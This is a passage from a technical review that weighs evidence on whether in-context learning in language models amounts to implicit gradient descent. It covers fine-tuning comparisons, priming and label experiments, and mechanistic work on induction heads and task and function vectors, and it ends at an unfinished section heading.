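Shen and colleagues argued against both claims on the ground that language models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations, while gradient descent is not. Let M be the original model, and let A and B be the same demonstrations in two different orders. A learning algorithm produces an updated model M_A from the first order and M_B from the second. If in-context learning is equivalent to this algorithm, then for every query x

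M(A, x) = M_A(x) and M(B, x) = M_B(x).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

M(A, x) − M(B, x) = M_A(x) − M_B(x).

The left side is the effect of demonstration order on in-context learning, and the right side is its effect on the algorithm. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the demonstrations before each step, so M_A and M_B are identical and the right side is zero. A language model's predictions change with the order, so the left side is not zero, and in-context learning can't be equivalent to full-batch gradient descent.

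The proof is correct, but it would rule out much more than gradient descent. Ordinary least squares and ridge regression don't depend on the order of the examples either, so by the same argument no order-sensitive model computes them exactly. A model might still approximate one of these methods, and the effect of order would be part of its error.

The argument also does not apply to gradient descent that updates after each demonstration, because the result can then depend on their order. Suppose the demonstrations are x = (1, 0) with y = 1 and x = (1, 1) with y = 0, the weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5. One pass in this order gives the weights (0.25, −0.25), while the reverse order gives (0.5, 0). For the query (0, 1), the predictions are −0.25 and 0. Deutch and colleagues make this point in reply to Shen and colleagues, and add that Dai and colleagues had already fine-tuned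 on one demonstration at a time. Akyürek and colleagues' hand-built transformer also processes the demonstrations one at a time, and a causal mask would make even von Oswald and colleagues' construction sensitive to order.

Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this reply by testing stochastic gradient descent and Adam (a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight), both of which depend on the order of the examples. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders, measured how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied across the orders, and then combined the results. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than any of the gradient methods, and experiments with GPT-J and Qwen-7B gave the same result.

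However, they first measured the fine-tuned models after 20 passes through the demonstrations, then every 20 passes up to 200. Repeated passes remove the effect of order when a model can fit all the data. In the example above, both orders eventually lead to the weights (1, −1), and after 20 passes their predictions differ by only 0.001. Shen and colleagues also found that sensitivity to order fell as training continued.

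The implicit gradient descent account proposes far fewer steps than fine-tuning to convergence. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so it could take at most 32 steps at one per layer, and Dai and colleagues used a single pass. Measuring order sensitivity after one pass would have been a fairer test. The experiment is good evidence that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning to convergence, but it provides little evidence about either claim when the number of steps is small.

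### LLaMA-7B on four datasets

In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight demonstrations and compared its predictions with those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples. They used AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE, which, like CB, tests whether one statement follows from another. They fine-tuned the copies for 200 passes at each of four learning rates.

They measured accuracy over the whole vocabulary, counting an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable of all tokens. They also calculated token overlap, the share of the ten most probable tokens that two models have in common, and a related measure that accounts for the probabilities.

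In-context learning was more accurate than fine-tuning in most settings and improved faster as demonstrations were added. Token overlap between the two methods was low, and consistently lower than the overlap between two prompts with the same demonstrations in a different order. In a separate comparison on AGNews, the gap between the methods was about the same for models from 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

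The overlap results are less decisive than they look, because fine-tuned models also differed from each other. When Shen and colleagues compared copies fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes over the training data, most pairs had little overlap, except early in training. They take this as a sign of how drastically fine-tuning changes a model. But if two runs of gradient descent can fail the overlap test, a method that fails it could still be gradient descent. A convincing test would need to use fine-tuning settings that have been shown to produce similar models, preferably in few steps.

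For each dataset, at least one fine-tuned version had nearly the same accuracy as in-context learning when both used a single demonstration. Shen and colleagues don't treat this as support for equivalence, because the matching version was different for each dataset, the output probabilities still differed, and adding a second demonstration usually helped in-context learning much more than fine-tuning. The first reason is the most persuasive, since if the model were performing gradient descent, its settings could not be picked separately for each dataset after seeing the results.

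The researchers also fine-tuned LLaMA on many more examples.

| Dataset | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples | On 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

They report that fine-tuning on the larger sets did about as well as in-context learning with a few demonstrations. The figure for CB is puzzling, because Deutch and colleagues count only 250 training examples in that dataset. They suggest that demonstrations may help the model recognise a task it already knows, whereas fine-tuning on eight examples overfits.

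This difference in data efficiency counts against the strong claim. It is much less of a problem for the weaker claim, because a small implicit model that uses good features has far fewer weights to fit than LLaMA and could learn from eight examples with less overfitting.

Shen and colleagues tried to test the weaker claim by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, either near the middle of the model or among the last four layers. They chose a value matrix because von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores the implicit model's starting weights in one. They found similar gaps between in-context learning and fine-tuning. But the construction changes only the activations and leaves the value matrix fixed, so fine-tuning that matrix tests the strong claim for one matrix rather than the weaker claim.

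They acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models and that a hypothesis covering every model and task may be too strong. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

### Results from newer models

Later studies have repeated the comparison on more capable models. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers fine-tuned the models until they were about as accurate as they had been with five demonstrations in the prompt, then looked for clusters in the activations at the last token of each prompt.

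With demonstrations, the early layers grouped questions by subject. In Llama-3-8B, the agreement between clusters and subjects rose from below 0.27 without demonstrations to 0.82 with five, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning instead sharpened the grouping in the later layers, which was by the letter of the answer. The same accuracy can thus come from quite different internal states. However, MMLU supplies separate demonstrations for each subject, so the prompt contained information about the subject that the fine-tuned model did not receive. This probably explains some of the clustering.

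Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models on the demonstrations until convergence. The fine-tuned models' attention outputs aligned poorly with those produced by putting the demonstrations in the prompt, especially in the middle layers. The prompted and fine-tuned models also differed in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With four AGNews examples, Qwen3-4B's average mismatch was 0.13 with prompting and 0.52 after fine-tuning, although accuracy was about 30% in both cases.

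They next trained models to reproduce the attention outputs that demonstrations cause, then fine-tuned them on the labels as usual. With four examples from SST-2, Qwen3-4B reached 90.4% accuracy this way, compared with 65.2% for fine-tuning alone and 85.4% for in-context learning. Changing the weights can therefore provide much of the benefit of demonstrations, but ordinary gradient descent on the same examples did not produce the necessary change. This is strong evidence against the strong claim, at least for fine-tuning to convergence.

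Mishra and colleagues also report that the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost perpendicular to those from copying attention outputs. This result is harder to interpret because each change had a rank of only eight, and two small subspaces in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default. Comparing two ordinary fine-tuning runs from different random starts would show how much overlap to expect.

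Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) approached the question from the opposite direction in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, testing whether one real gradient step could replace text in the prompt. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights answered 87.7% of questions correctly with the passage in its prompt, and 47.3% after one gradient step on the passage instead. When the researchers trained the starting weights to make a single step as useful as possible, the score rose to 58.6%, or to 72.0% if the step changed only a small low-rank addition to the weights.

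After ordinary pretraining, a gradient step on a text evidently doesn't have the same effect as putting the text in the context. The passages supply facts rather than task demonstrations, so this bears only indirectly on in-context learning as defined here. It still casts some doubt on the strong claim, because the dual form treats all context tokens alike.

All these tasks involve language the models knew well. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used artificial languages instead, so that no model could benefit from having seen them before. A grammar with random choices generates strings from a small set of tokens, such as the digits 1 to 9. The researchers tested whether each model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than similar ungrammatical ones.

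One study compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, using up to 1,024 example strings. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language, the reverse of what Shen and colleagues found for text classification. The results of in-context learning also varied much more between models and depended on which tokens made up the language. The advantage of in-context learning on ordinary text may therefore come largely from what models learned in pretraining.

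Ghosh and colleagues also measured the correlation between the probabilities that the two methods gave to strings. The methods were similar when both had only partly learned a language, but they diverged as they became more proficient with more examples. The early similarity may exist only because both methods start from the same model. If in-context learning were a form of fine-tuning, the two should have stayed similar as they learned more from the same examples.

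### Comparisons with small classifiers

These experiments on newer models don't test the weaker claim directly, because they compare in-context learning with changes to the language model's own weights. *The Alchemy of Thought* comes closer by comparing in-context learning with small classifiers trained on the same examples. The paper gave ten examples at a time to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B, and to logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier, on six datasets. When the examples were highly relevant to the query, the language models' answers agreed well with those of both classifiers.

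This result is compatible with a small implicit model, but it does not favour one over a comparison with stored examples.

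## How language models respond to changed examples

Two learning algorithms can make the same predictions from ordinary demonstrations but different ones when a demonstration is surprising or mislabeled, or when the demonstrations follow a predictable order. Several groups have therefore changed the demonstrations in a language model's prompt and compared the model's response with what gradient descent and competing explanations predict.

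These tests need only a model's outputs, so researchers can also run them on commercial models. The tested models range from GPT-2 (2019) to a few open models from 2025, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Some of the effects below grow with model size, so the results may differ for models from 2026.

### Surprising sentences

English allows both "Alice gave Bob a book" (a double object) and "Alice gave a book to Bob" (a prepositional dative). People who have just read or heard a sentence in one form (the prime) become more likely to use that form in the next sentence (the target), which psycholinguists call structural priming. Priming is stronger when the prime's form is unusual for its verb. This is called the inverse frequency effect. "Give" is used more often with the double object, so "gave a book to Bob" primes more strongly than "gave Bob a book".

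Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) used this effect to test language models in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* They treated the prime as a demonstration of an unstated task, which is to repeat the prime's structure. This stretches the usual meaning of "demonstration", because the prime is not an input-output pair.

Gradient descent predicts the effect. Suppose the log-odds of the prepositional form are the sum of a preference s, which all verbs share, and the verb's own preference. Let p be the resulting probability of the prepositional form for the prime's verb. One gradient step on the log loss, with learning rate η, changes s by

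η(1 − p) after a prepositional prime, and −ηp after a double-object prime.

With η = 1, a prepositional prime raises s by 0.8 if p is 0.2, but by only 0.1 if p is 0.9. Both changes are straight lines with slope −η when plotted against p. Under a rival theory, transient activation, a structure stays active for a while after use, so the boost is the same for every verb and both lines are flat.

Zhou and colleagues built 92,400 prime-target pairs from 22 verbs, using different verbs in the two sentences of each pair. They estimated each verb's bias from the model's own probabilities, then measured how the probability of a prepositional target changed with the bias of the prime's verb. The table gives the slopes, with 95% confidence intervals, for sentences whose recipient is a pronoun.

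| Model | Slope after prepositional prime | Slope after double-object prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 (−0.049 to 0.072) | −0.007 (−0.058 to 0.044) |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 (−0.043 to 0.065) | −0.037 (−0.090 to 0.015) |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 (−0.067 to 0.026) | −0.086 (−0.126 to −0.045) |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059 (−0.113 to −0.005) | −0.099 (−0.134 to −0.063) |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078 (−0.121 to −0.035) | −0.078 (−0.114 to −0.043) |

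The two largest models show the effect after both kinds of prime, but GPT-2 does not show it after either. The effect is smaller than ordinary priming. In GPT-3, the type of prime shifts the target's probability by about 0.18, while the whole range of verb biases shifts it by 0.08. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on single primes. Both slopes were then negative, though clearly so only for double-object primes. So in GPT-2, fine-tuning on a prime and seeing it in context appear to work differently.

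With nouns instead of pronouns, every confidence interval included zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker with nouns because such sentences are rarer in training text. But after double-object primes, the slopes of the two largest models were steeper with nouns (−0.177 and −0.145), though much less certain. Without pronouns, GPT-3 strongly prefers the prepositional form, so the verbs probably cover too little of the range for a precise estimate. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024), which measured priming token by token, separately reports inverse frequency effects in language models.

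### A tally with the same signature

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the forward pass implicitly computes an error signal. The effect does count against a boost of fixed size, but a learner can produce it without computing an error. Imagine one that only counts. It has seen n sentences, a share p of them prepositional, and takes this share as its estimate for the next sentence. After one more prepositional sentence the estimate is

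(np + 1)/(n + 1) = p + (1 − p)/(n + 1),

and after a double-object sentence it falls by p/(n + 1). The changes depend on p exactly as in the gradient rule, with 1/(n + 1) in place of η, yet the learner stores two counts and never compares a prediction with an outcome. This tally is also what Bayesian updating gives if the learner starts with suitable beliefs about the share.

The inverse frequency effect is therefore evidence for a learner that changes more after an unexpected example, but gradient descent, counting and Bayesian inference all do this. To separate them, an experiment would need to test a prediction on which they differ, such as how quickly the influence of each new sentence declines. A learner that counts takes smaller steps as it sees more sentences, while gradient descent with a fixed learning rate scales every update by the same factor.

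Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) later looked for the error signal inside Llama models in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. They recorded activations at the target's verb after several primes, averaged them into a steering vector and added it to the model's activations on an unprimed sentence. In Llama 2 13B, vectors from layer 15 onwards (of 40) produced ordinary priming, but the slopes were positive, whereas the inverse frequency effect would make them negative. One likely reason is that the sentences used to build each vector all had the same verb, so the vector also reflects that verb's own preference.

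They then defined an error signal by subtracting 1 from the verb's bias for a prepositional prime, or 0 for a double-object prime. Editing the vectors along the direction that encodes this signal shifted the model's preferences as an error-driven account predicts. But the unedited vectors did not produce error-driven behaviour, and the researchers warn that the signal mostly reflects which structure the prime had. It is therefore unclear whether the models use an error signal during normal priming.

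### Regression on numbers written as text

Transformers trained on regression can closely match least squares. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested whether ordinary language models can do regression too. They wrote the examples as text, with labels such as "Feature 1" and "Output", and asked 12 models for the next output. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral, all from 2023 or early 2024.

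If a language model fits an implicit linear model by gradient descent, its errors should be close to those of linear regression when the data are linear, and large when the data follow a curve. A language model that copies from similar examples should make moderate errors on both kinds of data.

In one linear task, only one of three input variables affected the output. With 50 examples, the average absolute error was 0.12 for linear regression, 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus and 2.26 for GPT-4. Two standard tree-based methods, gradient boosting and random forests, had errors of 2.58 and 5.32. Claude's error is close to the lowest possible, because the researchers rounded the inputs to two decimals, and with weights averaging 50 this alone causes an error of about 0.125. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 also did better than nearest neighbours on all four linear tasks, so copying from similar examples can't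 explain their accuracy.

A linear implicit model doesn't fit the results on curves, though. One new test function was a rising line with waves in it,

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100),

and eight of the ten most accurate methods on it were language models. On another nonlinear benchmark, known as Friedman #2, Claude 3 Opus lost only to linear regression with polynomial features. The models did poorly on functions from random neural networks. If they use gradient descent, the implicit model must have features that can represent many curves, or the model must choose between several kinds of function.

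Vacareanu and colleagues also measured how errors fell as examples accumulated. They added up each model's prediction errors and checked whether the total grew most like n, √n or log n. These correspond, respectively, to an error per prediction that stays constant, falls like 1/√n or falls like 1/n.

| Task | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one of three inputs matters | 1/n | 1/n | constant | 1/n |
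| Linear, both inputs matter | 1/n | 1/√n | constant | 1/n |
| Line with waves | 1/n | 1/n | 1/√n | constant |
| Friedman #2 | 1/√n | 1/√n | constant | constant |
| Friedman #1 | constant | constant | constant | constant |

The classification is rough, because it picks the best of three curves over short runs. Still, the stronger models clearly learned from additional examples, and GPT-4 continued to improve between 20 and 500 examples. On the line with waves, linear regression stopped improving but the language models did not. But almost any sensible learner improves with more data, so falling errors are weak evidence of which algorithm the models use, and Vacareanu and colleagues do not claim to have identified it. Asking the models how they made their predictions isn't reliable either, since their explanations sometimes disagreed with the numbers they predicted.

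### Random and flipped labels

An older series of experiments changed the labels in the demonstrations. Min, Lyu and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that random labels hardly reduced accuracy on common classification tasks in models up to the size of GPT-3. This was surprising because a classifier trained from scratch on random labels learns nothing useful.

One explanation of in-context learning is task recognition, in which the demonstrations only show the model which familiar task to perform. Another is task learning, in which the model learns the mapping from inputs to labels from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations label favourable reviews "negative", a model that only recognises the task should still call new favourable reviews positive, while a model that learns the mapping should call them negative.

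Gradient descent predicts chance accuracy with random labels only if the implicit model starts with no knowledge of the task. Suppose instead that it starts with knowledge from pretraining. Let x be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let y be 1 for the label "positive" and −1 for "negative". The model predicts y from the sign of wx, and w starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, each step moves w a fifth of the way towards the average of xy over the demonstrations.

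| Labels | Average of xy | w after 1 step | w after 4 steps | w at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 0 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Flipped | −1 | 0.6 | −0.18 | −1 |

While w is positive, the model gives the usual answers. After a few steps on random labels, it is still completely accurate but less confident. On flipped labels, it gives the usual answers at first and the flipped ones after more steps. High accuracy with random labels is therefore compatible with gradient descent if there are few steps.

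*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) found that small models mostly ignored flipped labels, while the largest ones followed them. Recognizing a task from pretraining can't by itself explain the largest models' behavior. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2024) examined the probabilities models assigned to answers and found that random labels made them worse. It also found that flipped labels did not fully overcome the preferences from pretraining. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao et al., 2023) tested task recognition and task learning separately. Task learning improved with model size and more demonstrations, while recognition changed much less.

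A Bayesian learner with a strong initial belief in the usual labels would also keep predicting them at first and later switch to the changed ones. The label experiments do show that both recognition and learning occur, and that how much each contributes depends on the model.

*Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) adds evidence about recognition by measuring how far prompts bring out text that a model memorised in training. Demonstrations without their labels were the most effective element at doing this. Unlabelled inputs give a learner no outputs to fit, so fitting outputs can't explain the effect. Memorisation and accuracy were strongly correlated when demonstrations helped, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation of the training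 corpus but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

### Invented labels and predictable orders

Meaningless labels largely rule out recognition. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line through the grid of pairs separated the classes, and its angle varied between tasks. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, from 2024, and repeated some experiments on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, all from 2025.

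Researchers gave Llama the same examples either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, up to 200 per class. The two methods reached similar accuracy at similar speeds. As in Ghosh and colleagues' tests on artificial languages, prompting lacked the advantage it has in ordinary text classification.

In-context learning and fine-tuning differed more in their errors than in their accuracy. In context, the model favoured a diagonal boundary, as if the task were to pick the larger number. Its predictions made a 30-degree boundary steeper than it was and a 60-degree one flatter. This bias was weaker with fine-tuning. After only a few examples, the prompted model also extended labels along rows and columns, so an example with 37 as its first number influenced its predictions for other pairs starting with 37.

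Gradient descent can produce the row-and-column pattern. Suppose the implicit model has a separate weight for each possible first number and each possible second number. One step on an example then changes only the weights of its two numbers, which shifts predictions toward the example's label only for pairs with the same first or second number. A rule that copies labels from pairs with a shared number would produce the same pattern. The pattern is therefore evidence about how the model represents its inputs, but not about which algorithm it applies to them.

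Changing the order of the examples had a larger effect. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated, the model predicted the next label in the pattern for every query in all ten sets of examples, whatever the numbers were. It did so even for pairs whose labels were in the prompt. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Alternating the labels should hardly matter to a learner that fits labels to number pairs, because the examples are as informative as before. Even gradient descent with one update per example is sensitive to order mainly because recent examples have more influence. A next-token predictor, however, can use the alternation to predict every label after the first few. The result counts against an implicit model that receives only the pair of numbers. It doesn't rule out one that also receives the previous label, since gradient descent could then learn the alternation too.

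### Tasks from formal languages

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran a much larger study, with 1.89 million predictions per model. The nine tasks included deciding whether a binary string has an even number of zeros (parity), finding a fixed pattern in a string and checking whether one string reverses another. The inputs contained almost no natural language. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, from 2023 and 2024, and the study excluded reasoning models.

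Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful in a typical few-shot prompt. Replacing the instructions with random words lowered accuracy at first, but with enough examples the models did almost as well as with the original instructions, so they were evidently learning from the examples. Accuracy varied widely between tasks that look similar, from 94% on pattern matching to 61% on reversal, in the best setting for each. Because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, a model that learned the task could score at most 95%.

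On half of the tasks, a conventional method such as a decision tree or nearest neighbours was more accurate than the language models were on average. The comparison is uneven, because the conventional methods trained on 2,000 examples and the prompts contained at most 100.

One variant gave GPT-4o only examples with the answer "no". A classifier trained from scratch on these examples would always answer "no" and get about half of a balanced test right. GPT-4o was at least as accurate as it was with ordinary examples. However, most of the prompts also described the task in words, and the examples may have mattered less than the description. This weakens what would otherwise look like strong evidence against the model fitting a classifier to the examples.

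Accuracy also fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, most of all when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. This standard is demanding because a learner must stay accurate on test inputs from a different distribution, whereas the usual theory of learnability requires accuracy only on the distribution that supplied the examples. Nearly all the conventional methods in the study also lost accuracy as the inputs changed. Models trained by gradient descent often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the fall in accuracy isn't evidence against the implicit gradient descent account.

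### Logistic regression or nearest neighbours

*The Alchemy of Thought* tests more directly which kind of learner the model's predictions resemble. They should agree more with logistic regression if the model fits a linear classifier by gradient descent, and more with nearest neighbours if attention simply weights stored examples by similarity. The table shows Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o-mini's agreement with each classifier on 50 queries per dataset, with ten examples per query. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

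| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| News Category (topics) | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive text) | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SemEval-2019 (sentiment) | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| AuTexTification (human or machine text) | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The paper concludes that in-context learning is closer to nearest neighbours than to logistic regression. But the average agreement is 0.49 for nearest neighbours and 0.48 for logistic regression, and logistic regression agrees better on two of the six datasets. With 50 queries, a gap of 0.03 can come from one or two answers.

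The design also makes the classifiers hard to tell apart. The ten examples in each prompt were the training examples most similar to the query. An unweighted nearest-neighbour vote over those ten returns the most common label in the prompt, so a model could match its predictions without comparing the query to any example. Logistic regression used weighted word counts, a much cruder description of the text than a language model's activations. With better features, its predictions might have matched the model's more often.

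The language models often did better than both classifiers when the examples were less relevant to the query. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini was right 92% of the time with ten examples, compared with 72% for nearest neighbours and 73% for logistic regression. It must have used knowledge from pretraining, which is consistent with task recognition. A sharper test would count only the queries on which the two classifiers disagree and check which classifier's answers the language model matches more often.

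### Generalising from the same information

If demonstrations act like fine-tuning of the model's own weights, as the strong claim holds, a model should draw the same conclusions from a text in its prompt as from fine-tuning on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tests this with invented datasets, so that pretraining can't supply the answers. Pretrained models received the same kinds of information either in context or through fine-tuning, then answered test questions that required different types of generalisation.

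In-context learning generalised better than fine-tuning in some cases. The paper also proposes adding a model's in-context inferences to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation from fine-tuning on the invented datasets and on other benchmarks.

The remedy suggests why in-context learning and fine-tuning differ. Suppose a text says that Anna is taller than Ben, and the question is who is shorter. If the text is in the prompt, the model can apply its general ability to reason about heights. Fine-tuning on the text makes that sentence more probable, but may not do the same for "Ben is shorter than Anna". Adding the second sentence to the training data supplies the missing inference.

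These differences are further evidence against the strong claim, but not against a small implicit model, because that model's features could already include the inference about Ben.

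## Mechanisms found inside language models

Some researchers study how a pretrained language model learns from demonstrations by changing activations partway through the forward pass and measuring the effect on the output. Few of them set out to test the implicit gradient descent account, but that account implies what information should move where in the model.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that in-context learning comes mainly from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. For example, if a text contains "Dr Singh" and later "Dr" again, and each word is a single token, an induction head makes "Singh" more probable as the next token.

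This takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position of "Singh" also records that "Dr" came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Dr" has a query vector that matches the keys of positions preceded by "Dr". It therefore attends to "Singh" and copies that token's identity forward as the prediction. A single layer can't do this, because in the first layer the key at "Singh" depends only on that token and its position.

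Olsson and colleagues studied small models with one to three attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The models became better at using context at the same point in training as induction heads formed, and removing these heads made them worse at it. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This measure includes every benefit of earlier text, such as help with repeated names, so it is much broader than learning from demonstrations. Oddly, removing most other heads increased the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that damaging ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for the context to help with.

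### Induction as a gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that induction heads are a special case of in-context learning by gradient descent. As with induction heads, one layer in their account copies each output next to its input, and a later layer compares the inputs with the query. They trained a two-layer attention model on regression prompts with inputs and outputs in separate tokens, and its loss matched the loss after one step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the neighbouring token but not to the others. This is good evidence that the first layer had learned to copy, though in a small regression model.

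The connection can be made exact for language. Represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own place, and treat every pair of neighbouring tokens as a demonstration, with xᵢ as the earlier token and yᵢ as the later one. After one gradient step from zero weights on the squared error, the scores for the token that follows x are

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

The dot product is 1 when xᵢ and x are the same token and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts how often each token has followed x. In the sequence "a b a c a b a", "b" follows "a" twice and "c" follows it once, so the score for "b" is twice the score for "c".

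An induction head with sharply focused softmax attention averages over the same three positions and gives 2/3 to "b" and 1/3 to "c". Least squares gives the same numbers, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the outputs that followed "a". The head's computation can therefore be described equally well as a scaled gradient step, least squares or a table of frequencies. Von Oswald and colleagues' suggestion is correct, but it provides no reason to describe induction heads as doing gradient descent rather than counting.

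Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found a more general version of these heads in small models trained from scratch on formal languages. They generated each language with a random automaton, a machine with about 4 to 12 states that emits a symbol whenever it moves between them. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the test languages were new to the model. Transformers did better than recurrent and convolutional networks, and their predictions were close to those of a smoothed n-gram model. An n-gram model of this kind finds earlier occurrences of the last few symbols, counts what came next, and uses shorter sequences when the longer ones are rare.

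The transformers had developed "n-gram heads", which match several preceding symbols, whereas an induction head matches one. The formula above still applies if x stands for the last few symbols together, and gradient descent is still just another way to describe counting. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues also built n-gram heads into a language model with 340 million weights. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, by up to 6.7% on ordinary text. N-gram heads are therefore useful for language, but the experiment does not show that language models develop them on their own.

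### Task vectors

An induction head can only repeat a token from the prompt. After "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", the answer "Lima" has to come from elsewhere. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the forward pass handles such prompts in two stages. The first turns the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and the second applies θ to the query x:

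T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)), with θ = A(S).

Here T is the whole model, A is the learning stage and f is the application stage. This division resembles the implicit gradient descent account, with θ as the implicit model's parameters, but it does not specify how A computes θ.

To extract a task vector, the researchers give the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Egypt →", and record the activation at the last arrow after layer L. They then run the model on "Peru →" alone, replace the arrow's activation after layer L with the recorded vector, and let the remaining layers run. The vector contains nothing about Peru because it was recorded with the dummy query, and the second prompt contains no demonstrations. If the model answers "Lima", the vector must have supplied the task.

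Hendel and colleagues tested the procedure on 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, choosing the layer L on separate data. It kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations, whereas they reached only 10–20% without demonstrations or a vector. The best layer was at an intermediate depth in every model.

They also tested cases where the demonstrations and an inserted vector conflicted. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other conflicts, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers evidently rely mainly on the vector even when they can attend to the demonstrations.

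Among designs for implicit gradient descent, these results fit Akyürek and colleagues' hand-built transformer better than von Oswald and colleagues' layers. In the Akyürek design, the activations contain the weights of the implicit model, and these could be moved to a new query. In the von Oswald design, the query's token holds only the current prediction for that query, so a vector taken from "Egypt →" would carry a prediction for Egypt and would not help with Peru.

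### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified the attention heads that carry this information. For each task, they first averaged each head's output at the last token over many ordinary prompts. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled labels, which no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the ordinary prompts. The head's score is

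p(correct answer, with the replacement) − p(correct answer, without it),

averaged over prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, they kept the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

The researchers add a function vector to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the network, whereas a task vector overwrites the activation. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation. It counts only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so it shows how much of the model's existing performance the vector recovers.

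| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Choosing particular heads mattered, since adding GPT-J's average activation for a whole layer instead gave only 9.5% accuracy without demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When completing a sentence about what a word "means", GPT-J gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

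Adding a function vector in the late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a procedure in later layers and does not carry out the task itself. They compare the vector to a reference to a function in a computer program. That comparison suggests that the model selects a procedure it already has rather than fitting a new one.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

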